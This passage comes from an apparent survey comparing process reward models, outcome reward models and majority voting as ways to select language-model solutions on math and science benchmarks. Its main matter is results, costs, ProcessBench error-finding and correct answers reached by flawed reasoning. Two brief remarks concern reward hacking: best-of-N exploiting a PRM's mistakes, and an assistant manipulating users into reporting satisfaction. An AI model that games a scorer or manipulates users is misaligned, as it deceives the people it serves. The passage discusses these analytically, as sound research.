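| PRM, labels from the large PRM | steps 1–5 good, step 6 bad | steps 1–5 good, step 6 bad |
| ORM, labels from the large PRM | solution wrong | solution wrong |
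| ORM, labels from the final answer | solution wrong | solution correct |

The PRM and the ORM in the second row use labels from the same judge, and those labels agree on every solution, so a difference in their performance measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is. The two ORMs differ in how they treat solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

When each scorer chose from 500 candidates, the PRM was clearly the best of the three at every training set size. The ORM trained on labels from the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of the one trained on final-answer labels. So knowing where a solution first goes wrong helped in its own right, and so did removing false positives from the outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues consider the ORM with labels from the large PRM the more relevant baseline, because false positives may be unusually common in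 MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader.

This experiment is the best evidence in the early literature that step labels train a better selector. However, the labels came from a much stronger model that had probably learned from human labels on many of the same problems, so the small PRM was partly imitating that model. A team without such a model could not expect labels of the same quality. The experiment shows that a PRM can beat an ORM on equal terms, but it did not compare the small models with voting, as was done for the large ones.

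### How much the choice of solutions matters

Experiments with the same small models helped explain how the large PRM did so well with relatively few solutions. Lightman and colleagues first trained a small scorer on one solution per problem and used it to rank 1,000 more for each. From these they built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM then labelled the selected solutions.

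"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates active learning's 2.6-fold advantage over random sampling by comparing how quickly accuracy rose with the number of labelled solutions under each method. The model trained on the largest actively selected set scored slightly below the trend. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety, since that set used 200 of the 1,000 solutions available for each problem.

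If the same factor applied to the large models, the PRM's 75,000 selected solutions would have been worth about 195,000 random ones, still only about a sixth of what the ORM had. Good selection may therefore explain part of the PRM's efficiency, but it doesn't make up for the difference in quantity, and the small-scale PRM beat both ORMs without such selection.

### Fresh exam questions

Old competition problems appear on many websites, often with solutions, and some may have been in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues had tried to filter MATH problems out of their additional mathematical text, but rephrased copies are hard to detect. They expected any leak to affect all three selectors about equally. As a further check, they used questions from exams released after they compiled the pretraining data. Some were from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students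 take for college credit, and others were from the AMC 10 and 12, the contests that lead to AIME. The generator wrote 100 candidates per question.

| Exam | Questions | Plain vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

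The PRM came first on every exam, including two in subjects outside mathematics. The samples are small, and its lead in physics is only two questions, but the consistent ranking makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain the result on MATH-500.

The totals combine very different results from the AP exams and the AMC. The ORM did worse than the vote on all three AP exams, so its overall lead of 2.5 points comes entirely from the AMC. The PRM's lead over the vote was also much larger on the AMC, at about 20 points compared with about 7 on the AP exams combined. The most common answer on the AMC was wrong two times out of three, which left more room for a scorer to improve on the vote. On the AP exams it was usually right, so a scorer had to be accurate to avoid replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

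### Reconciling the two studies

The process reward model (PRM) barely beat the outcome reward model (ORM) on GSM8K but clearly beat it on MATH. Lightman and colleagues used a more capable model, harder problems and far more step labels than the earlier study, and they think the additional labels explain why the results differed. In their small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on a few labelled solutions performed about as well as an ORM trained on many, and it did better when both had the same number.

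The ORM had about 440 times as many training solutions as the PRM in the GSM8K study, and about 16 times as many in the MATH study. If a few step-labelled solutions are worth many outcome-labelled ones, neither the PRM's tie in the first study nor its win in the second is surprising.

Still, nobody tested the explanation by adding more step labels on GSM8K, and other causes could have contributed. The ORM already approximated step checking on GSM8K, which left less for step labels to add. This may happen less on competition problems, where a checker has to follow longer arguments. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, which would have kept the two close together. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels helped small models too, which makes GPT-4's capability a less likely explanation, but they did not vary benchmark difficulty separately.

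The comparison also depends on whether supervision is measured in solutions or in human work. The PRM needs far fewer solutions than the ORM but more human work, because a person had to read each step to label it, while a program can check the ORM's final answers against a key. The ORM loses this advantage when no answer key exists.

### Selection without human labels

At the end of 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues used Math-Shepherd, the PRM they had trained on Monte Carlo labels, to choose among 256 candidates from open models fine-tuned for mathematics. An ORM served as a further baseline. With DeepSeek-67B as the generator, the accuracies were:

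| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| ORM | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| PRM | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Vote weighted by the PRM | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The PRM trained on automatic step labels thus beat both the vote and the ORM, but the gains were modest. Its lead over the ORM was about nine problems on each benchmark, and its lead over the vote on MATH-500 was about eight. With LLaMA2-70B as the generator, the PRM beat the vote on MATH-500 by a larger margin of 5.1 points.

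Weighting the vote helped on the hard problems and hurt slightly on the easy ones. This fits the explanation that such differences depend on the strength of the scorer, since the PRM was much more reliable on the easy GSM8K problems and needed less correction by a vote. If agreement were mainly useful on easy problems, we would expect the opposite result.

### Conditions behind the gains

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues summarised this early work as having demonstrated that PRMs outperform ORMs but need more high-quality training data. The size of the advantage varied a great deal, as the PRM's leads in percentage points show:

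| Test | Lead over the vote | Lead over the ORM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| GSM8K, Peiyi Wang and colleagues | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500, Peiyi Wang and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MATH-500, Lightman and colleagues | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Fresh exams, Lightman and colleagues | 11.6 | 9.1 |

On grade-school problems, almost all of the improvement over voting came from using a trained scorer of any kind, and step labels added less than a point. Step labels made a large difference only when humans supplied hundreds of thousands of them and the questions were harder. The case for a learned scorer over a plain vote was therefore stronger in these years than the case for a PRM over an ORM, at least for final answers.

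The main results also came from conditions that favoured PRMs, because the selectors chose from large pools of 96 to 1,860 candidates. Lightman and colleagues found that the gap between the PRM and the vote widened as the pool grew, so someone who can generate only eight or ten candidates should expect a smaller benefit. Even with the same pool, a PRM requires labels, training and a further pass over every solution by a large model, whereas a vote takes almost no compute once the candidates exist.

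The scorers were also strong relative to the generators. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues each built their scorers and generators from the same base model. When the scorer was much weaker than the generator, as when the DeBERTa classifier scored solutions from code-davinci-002, relying on the scorer alone was far worse than voting. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found the same when they used a small PRM to choose among a larger generator's solutions. A strong enough scorer becomes harder to find as generators improve, because a new generator may be stronger than any scorer available for it.

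Finally, the PRMs in the two studies with human labels were trained on solutions from the same generator they later judged, or from an earlier stage of it. Math-Shepherd is a partial exception, since smaller models wrote its training solutions. A mismatch between generators can matter a lot. In 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found PRM800K, the human labels on GPT-4's solutions, largely ineffective for use with a PaLM 2 model. Even simple best-of-N selection easily turned up solutions that exploited the PRM's mistakes. The paper suggests that the cause may have been that PaLM 2's solutions were too different from GPT-4's, and it used Monte Carlo labels based on the PaLM 2 model instead.

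The PRM of Lightman and colleagues remained effective on chemistry and physics questions when its usual generator produced the solutions. A new generator may degrade a PRM's performance more than a new subject does, although the two teams' models differed in too many ways to be sure. The early results are a poor guide to how a ready-made PRM will compare with self-consistency when used with a different generator.

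## Later comparisons, in which voting often matches or beats step scoring

By 2025, several teams had publicly released PRMs, and open generators had become much better at mathematics. Researchers could pair a PRM with a generator whose solutions it had not been trained on. In many of these pairings, plain majority voting was at least as accurate as the PRM.

### Eight samples on seven benchmarks

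Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. The seven benchmarks included GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, as well as Minerva Math (university-level quantitative problems) and MMLU STEM (multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). Each PRM returned the solution with the highest product of step scores. The first three PRMs the team trained all lost to the vote on average:

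| Selector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 66.2% |
| PRM, hard Monte Carlo labels | 65.5% |
| PRM, human labels from PRM800K | 64.9% |
| PRM, soft Monte Carlo labels | 64.4% |
| Ceiling (pass@8) | 74.7% |

A shortage of data probably isn't the cause, since the Monte Carlo labels covered solutions to about 500,000 problems. The losses also varied by benchmark. On GSM8K, MATH and College Math, all three PRMs scored within a point of the vote. Most of the deficit for the PRM trained on human labels came from Minerva Math, where it was 4.1 points behind, and MMLU STEM, where it was 2.9 behind. Seven PRMs from other teams did no better, averaging between 61.6% and 64.9%.

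The team then trained two new PRMs on data filtered for agreement between Monte Carlo labels and a judge. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 67.6% and the 72-billion version 69.3%. The smaller one beat the vote on every benchmark, by an average of 1.4 points. The larger one led by 3.1 points on average, about a third of the gap between the vote and the ceiling. With the same generator, candidates and scorer size, changing the training data was enough to move a PRM from below the vote to above it.

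The 72-billion-parameter result is weaker evidence for step scores in particular, because an ORM of that size averaged 68.9%. Most of the improvement over voting therefore seems to come from using a scorer ten times as large as the generator. Zhang and colleagues also had a general reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, compare the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. It averaged 67.6%, the same as the smaller PRM.

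The PRMs helped less when the generator was larger. With eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, voting averaged 70.2%, the smaller PRM 69.9%, the larger PRM 70.7% and the ORM 70.8%.

### Voting across independently trained models

Since samples from one model often share mistakes, Liu tested whether a vote across different models would do better. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates for each problem. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates. The selector returned the candidate whose answer matched the most of these four solutions, and broke ties in favor of the answer more common among the candidates.

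Liu compared this cross-model vote with self-consistency and four trained scorers on the same 12 candidates. The scorers included ThinkPRM, a generative PRM, and AceMath-72B-RM, an ORM.

| Selector | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 95.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 32.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
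| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 26.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Cross-model vote | 96.6% | 35.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Ceiling | 98.6% | 53.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

Ordinary self-consistency beat all three PRMs on MATH-500 and all four scorers on GPQA. The cross-model vote did even better, although its five-problem lead over the ORM on MATH-500 could be chance. The exception was AIME 2024, where the larger Qwen PRM solved four more problems than self-consistency and the ORM reached the ceiling. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a few answers. The paper also has a single author.

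It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the models making different mistakes. Some panel members were better at AIME 2024 than the generator, so the panel may have picked correct candidates partly by solving the problems itself. When the panel could give any answer, not just one from the 12 candidates, its majority was right on 70.0% of the problems. Removing Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek raised that figure to about 77%, while removing the Claude and Kimi models lowered it to 50%.

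Liu tried to separate the two effects by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from each model, matched for average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence that diversity itself helps therefore comes mainly from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

Cross-model voting fails when every model makes the same mistake. Liu calls the frequency of this the shared-error floor and models it as

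Floor = s^M · Π_{j=0}^{M−1} [((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j)], with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model gives the popular wrong answer when it errs. The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. For four models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.5, this probability is 12%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. All four would give the same wrong answer 0.8% of the time if s were 0.5, and 5.1% of the time if s were 0.8.

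The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of questions with ten options each. The GPQA figure represents six questions, and on two of them the grading program had misread correct answers. In one of the real errors, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kJ per gram. A unanimous panel was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, so unanimity gives an overseer weaker evidence of correctness on GPQA.

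### Results that favour PRMs

PRMs still clearly outperform voting in some settings, especially with small generators. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without step labels or known answers. They had a language model read several solutions together and used the probabilities it gave to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step to estimate where each solution's first error was. They then trained the PRM to predict those locations.

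With 256 candidates from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best method using this PRM was a tree search, which beat voting by an average of 6.9 points in accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks. The search uses the PRM to decide which partial solutions to continue, so its candidates differed from those in the vote. Best-of-N, which chooses among finished solutions, beat voting by 4.1 points. The PRM had 14 billion parameters and the generator had one billion. With larger generators, Gadetsky and colleagues found that voting was a strong baseline and that the tree search did worse.

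They also compared ten PRMs on eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. All ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, with a ceiling of 69.1%. The improved 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM from Zhang's team scored 0.2 points below another released PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, although Zhang's team had found it 3.0 points better on the same three benchmarks. One possible reason is that Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which suits PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels and may have failed to use the Qwen PRM's better scoring of earlier steps.

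Chi and Wang report that their PRM, the one trained on planted errors, averaged 61.5% on seven tests of logic and language, compared with 54.0% for a vote among eight candidates. Qwen-2.5-7B generated the candidates, and the PRM won on six of the seven tests. A publicly released scorer adapted to mathematics reached 61.0% on the same candidates, so nearly all of the advantage was available without training on planted errors.

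Their result for Llama-3.1-8B is less reliable. The reported averages are 59.1% for the PRM and 57.4% for the vote, but the vote's seven individual scores average 60.9%, which would put it ahead. One of those scores must be wrong, since the vote gets 72.0% on a temporal reasoning test where the ceiling is 60.4%. Without that test, the two selectors' averages are within half a point.

Chen, Wang and colleagues make the broadest case for PRMs in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, presented at AAAI in 2026. They built PRMs from seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy rose quickly with size at first and then more slowly. To study the training data, they took 400,000 examples each from PRM800K, Math-Shepherd, and a combination of the two that kept only steps where several language models agreed on the error. Training on the filtered combination gave the best results,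 which also beat voting.

They then compared four ways of using the same generation budget. Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and repeatedly returns to promising branches, was the most accurate. Beam search, which carries forward a fixed number of the best partial solutions, came next, followed by best-of-N and then voting. One reason for caution is that PRM800K was both a source of training data and one of the two mathematics test sets.

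Their PRMs also worked on programming, which neither PRM800K nor Math-Shepherd covers. A 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on mathematics chose among programs from three generators, with these averages over four coding benchmarks:

| Generator | One solution | Vote | Mathematics PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 60.8% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
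| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5% | 64.4% | 65.5% |

A PRM trained on code did slightly worse on average than the mathematics PRM with all three generators. Voting is at a disadvantage on this task because two correct programs rarely match as text. Liu instead treated programs as equal if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. When all the models' programs agreed in this way, 95.2% passed the hidden tests, compared with 52.9% when they didn't.

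A PRM that picks solutions less accurately than voting can still be useful for weighting the votes. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) derived step scores from models trained only on whole-solution labels. Two versions did worse than plain voting when their scores alone determined the choice, but both beat it when their scores weighted the votes. Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern with their weakest PRM.

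### Counting the cost

Most of these comparisons give each selector the same number of candidates. This favours PRMs, because voting needs no further model calls once the candidates exist, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) points out in a study of questions about video. A fairer test gives voting enough extra samples to match the computation the PRM uses for scoring.

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A PRM as large as the generator therefore doubles the arithmetic, so best-of-8 takes about as much computation as a vote among 16 solutions. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 72-billion-parameter PRM, best-of-8 takes about as much as a vote among 90. The difference in waiting time is smaller, because a model can read all the tokens of a solution at once but must write them one by one, though this advantage is lost if the PRM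 writes out its checks.

Extra samples are worth drawing only while they still improve the vote. Once the vote levels off, a good scorer is a better use of compute. In Liu's experiment, increasing the number of samples from 12 to 32 raised self-consistency's score on AIME 2024 from 36.7% to 43.3%, but selecting with the larger Qwen PRM gave 50.0% with 12 samples.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, directly measured the trade-off between checking steps and drawing more samples. They used a pipeline of general language models, rather than a PRM, that rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has judges check each one, and either certifies the answer or returns none. On 100 GPQA questions, the pipeline used an average of 44,761 output tokens per question, compared with 5,284 for one ordinary solution. Checking therefore used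 as many tokens as 8.5 further samples, or 19 if input tokens are included.

The pipeline certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were correct. For comparison, the team took a vote among eight samples and kept only the questions with enough agreement. This left 35 of the 100 questions, and the vote was correct on 82.9% of them. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. A vote among 30 samples, with a stricter agreement threshold, answered 41% of the questions with 92.7% accuracy and used 1.57 times the pipeline's total tokens.

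Some of the pipeline's work was wasted. In a separate diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the system failed to put the solution into the required form. A PRM that reads the solution as written avoids this waste.

Other studies that account for compute also give mixed results. When Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison with fixed time limits, best-of-N did best under tight limits, tree search did best with more time, and voting always came last. On MATH-500, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) found that checking selected partial solutions gave better accuracy than scoring finished ones with the same number of generations. But in *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), the least compute-intensive way to improve on mathematics was to let the model write a longer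 first solution. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, verification lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, while a vote among five samples raised it by 1.88 points but used about five times as many tokens.

Scorers that use less compute could make step scoring more competitive with voting. In *GICA*, Amiri, V and colleagues avoid scoring every step of every candidate. Their method uses the results for one step to estimate related steps, and stops once it has identified the top candidates with enough confidence. It matched the accuracy of scoring every step, with 4.6 times fewer calls to the verifier than competing methods of the same kind. Reducing calls matters most for PRMs that write long checks.

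Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, score candidates from the generator's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes as it writes, without rereading the text. A scorer with about 2 million parameters takes these vectors at the end of each step and ranks the candidates. It matched or beat a text-reading verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and benchmark. A scorer this small uses almost no compute compared with sampling, but the method needs access to the generator's internals. Although the scorer uses vectors from each step, it is trained on final-answer labels, with no labels for the steps themselves.

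### Why the results changed

Stronger generators are the most obvious explanation, and the data partly support it. The lead of a fixed PRM over the vote shrinks in each of these comparisons:

| PRM | Generator | Lead over the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7B | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72B | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 7B | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 72B | +0.5 |
| Mathematics PRM, on code | Coder-7B | +4.7 |
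| Mathematics PRM, on code | Coder-32B | +2.4 |
| Mathematics PRM, on code | QwQ-32B | +1.1 |

In the experiments by Zhang's team, moving to a larger, stronger generator narrowed the gap between the vote and the ceiling only from 8.5 points to 7.3. Yet the share of that gap captured by the larger PRM fell from 36% to 7%, evidently because the remaining mistakes were harder for the PRM to tell from correct solutions.

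The negative figure for Zhang and colleagues' smaller PRM comes mostly from multiple-choice science questions. With the larger generator, the PRM was 8.5 points worse than the vote on MMLU STEM but led by an average of 1.0 point on the other six benchmarks, not much less than its 1.5-point lead on those six with the smaller generator. They interpret the figure more broadly, as a sign that a 7-billion-parameter scorer has trouble supervising a generator ten times its size.

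Voting doesn't always win with a strong generator, either. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on mathematics problems with images. Voting beat best-of-N by 4 to 7 points for the three open models, but best-of-N won by 1.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most accurate of the five. The scorers were general models or the generator's own confidence, so the results are little evidence about PRMs, but they do show that the generator's accuracy alone doesn't determine which method works better.

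The number of candidates is another difference from the early studies, which drew between 96 and 1,860. Eight candidates give a good scorer few rare correct answers to find. Zhang and colleagues also ran their comparison with 64, and four benchmarks appear in both versions: MATH (or its 500-problem subset), Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and GaoKao 2023, a set of Chinese college-entrance problems in English. These are the average leads over the vote on those four:

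| PRM | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | −2.7 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | +3.0 | +3.9 |

The two versions may differ in other ways, so small changes mean little. But a larger pool doesn't help a weak PRM catch up. Math-Shepherd fell further behind, as one would expect if the extra candidates included more wrong solutions that it overrates. The best PRM gained a little, so small pools may understate the value of a very good scorer, but they can't be why the average one loses.

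A PRM can do worse when it judges solutions unlike those it was trained on, but this mismatch explains less than the early trouble with PRM800K and PaLM 2 might suggest. The first Monte Carlo PRMs from Zhang's team were trained on solutions from Qwen models much like the generator they later judged, and they still lost to the vote. The PRM trained on GPT-4's solutions scored between them. In the comparison of ten PRMs by Gadetsky and colleagues, the training solutions came from several model families, and the results were nearly identical. In these experiments, the quality of the labels mattered more than the mismatch.

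Results on MMLU STEM and GPQA suggest that unfamiliar subjects better explain some of the losses. Yet mathematics scorers beat the vote on programming and logic puzzles. This may be because checking a program or a logical argument takes skills also used in mathematics, whereas a model without the relevant knowledge can miss a wrong claim about chemistry. That would also fit Lightman and colleagues' success in chemistry and physics, since they built their PRM from GPT-4, which had considerable knowledge of both. No study here has tested this explanation directly.

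The last possible explanation is that modern reasoning models write long solutions in which they try things, find mistakes and start again. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) lists the difficulty of defining stepwise correctness among the obstacles for PRMs, and it is even harder to define in such solutions. Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 2, builds on it in step 3, then finds it and correctly redoes the work in steps 4 to 6. A PRM might score the steps 0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, which have a product of 0.016. A solution with six scores of 0.60 has a product of 0.047 and would rank higher, although the first solution's later scores suggest that it ends correctly. Using only the last step's score would fix this case but would ignore the scores of the earlier steps.

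There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The PRM's lead on programming was smaller with QwQ-32B, which reasons at length, than with the Coder model of the same size, but QwQ was also more accurate. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the PRM gave higher scores to a response that rethought its approach. In Liu's comparison, the prompt told the generator to number its steps and name the quantity computed in each, so the PRMs had clean steps to score, but they still lost to self-consistency on MATH-500. Messy reasoning probably does handicap step scoring, but it can't explain that result.

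### Conditions that favour each selector

The choice between voting and a PRM depends mainly on how good the PRM is relative to the generator on the problems at hand. A developer can check this by running both methods on the same candidate solutions, using only a few hundred problems with known answers.

| Selector | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | Answers are easy to match; the generator's most common answer is usually right; the available PRM is small, has noisy labels or doesn't know the subject; there is little computation to spare for scoring |
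| Vote across different models | Several models of similar strength are available, and they tend to make different mistakes; weakest where they share a convention or a misconception |
| Best-of-N with a PRM | The scorer is strong compared with the generator and has carefully filtered labels; voting has levelled off while correct answers remain in the pool; answers can't be matched, as with proofs |
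| Vote weighted by a PRM | Answers can be matched, and the PRM's scores carry some information but aren't reliable enough to choose alone |
| Search guided by a PRM | The generator is small, the PRM is reliable on partial solutions, and there is time for many scoring calls |

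## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

The comparisons so far measure how often a selector returns the correct final answer. A PRM is meant to distinguish sound steps from unsound ones, which final-answer accuracy measures only indirectly. Suppose three of eight candidates reach the correct answer through mistakes that cancel out, and the other five reach wrong answers. A perfect step checker would give all eight a low score, so its choice would be close to random. A scorer that ignored the steps and favoured likely answers could pick the correct answer every time, and would look like the better PRM.

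### Trace errors on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues measured the reasoning separately from the final answers. Their trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. They left out solutions with wrong answers because a program can easily filter those out by checking the answer, but that check misses wrong steps in solutions that end correctly. For each system, human raters marked the steps of its solutions to 200 GSM8K problems it had answered correctly.

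| Generator | Selector | Wrong final answers | Trace error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Plain vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Vote weighted by the ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | Vote weighted by the PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |
| Few-shot, trained on final answers | Plain vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
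| Few-shot, trained on final answers | Vote weighted by the ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1–22.8% |

The few-shot generator started from a prompt with five worked examples and was then trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, whether or not their steps were correct. With a plain vote, it was almost as accurate as the fine-tuned generator, but its correct answers were nearly twice as likely to come from solutions with a wrong step.

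The low end of each range counts a solution only if both raters found an error, and the high end counts it if either did. The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. Both raters found errors in only about a quarter of the plain vote's solutions that at least one of them marked as flawed. The ORM and the PRM differ by about two solutions out of 200, which is too small a gap to rank them. But with the fine-tuned generator, replacing the plain vote with either scorer cut trace error by more than half at both ends of the range, so that improvement is probably real. A plain vote can't reduce trace error this way because it chooses an answer and then returns a random solution that reached it.

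Uesato and colleagues picked one example from the few-shot generator because it was bad. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice each time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly computes 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and answers 12. The answer is right, but the reason given for the last multiplication is nonsense, and nothing in the generator's training penalised sentences like that.

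It is surprising that the ORM reduced trace error, because every solution in the measurement had a correct answer and the ORM had learned only from labels on final answers. It had probably learned something close to step checking, since it matched human step labels (85%) more closely than its own training labels (77%). When Uesato and colleagues trained the few-shot generator on the ORM's scores instead of on final answers, trace error also fell, from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the ORM weighting the vote in both cases.

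The warning that mathematics may be a special case applies here too. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction. Training an outcome reward model on those results would not teach it to score the step lower.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests error-finding directly, and on harder problems. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. For each solution, the model under test must name the earliest wrong step or declare that there is none. The benchmark ignores steps after the first error, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a wrong number is correct.

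Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics located the errors. Three of them read each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. Even with reference solutions to help them, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions that contained errors.

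The benchmark's score, F1, combines two accuracies. If a_e is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and a_c is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts, then

F1 = 2 · a_e · a_c / (a_e + a_c).

F1 is the harmonic mean of a_e, the percentage of errors a model finds, and a_c, the percentage of flawless solutions it accepts. It stays low unless both are high. A model that accepts everything has a_c = 100% and a_e = 0%, so its F1 is 0. One that finds 29.8% of errors and accepts 86.1% of flawless solutions has an F1 of 44.3.

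The table combines results from Zheng and colleagues with later ones from Zhang and colleagues, who belong to the same Qwen team.

| Model | Average F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
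| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 38.9 | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, as critic | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini, as critic | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Most PRMs of 2024 did badly outside grade-school problems. The best result came from o1-mini, a general reasoning model that was not trained as a PRM. Zheng and colleagues prompted it to critique each solution. Like a generative PRM, it can reason at length before it identifies a wrong step.

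The ORM's results limit how far we can generalise from the 85% agreement on GSM8K. In the best-of-8 test, the ORM was almost as accurate as the PRM of the same size, but its F1 on ProcessBench was half the PRM's. Zhang and colleagues had to score it on partial solutions, which ORMs don't usually see, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Still, an overseer who knew only the best-of-8 results would have expected the two models to be about equally good at finding mistakes.

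### How often a correct answer hides a mistake

ProcessBench contains equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so its annotations also show how often solutions that reach the right answer contain a wrong step.

| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 500 | 94 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 (32.2%) |
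| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 (51.8%) |

The share of correct answers reached by wrong reasoning rises with problem difficulty for every generator, and no generator is much worse than the others. The true shares may be higher, because annotators disagreed more about flawed solutions and Zheng and colleagues discarded any solution the annotators couldn't agree on.

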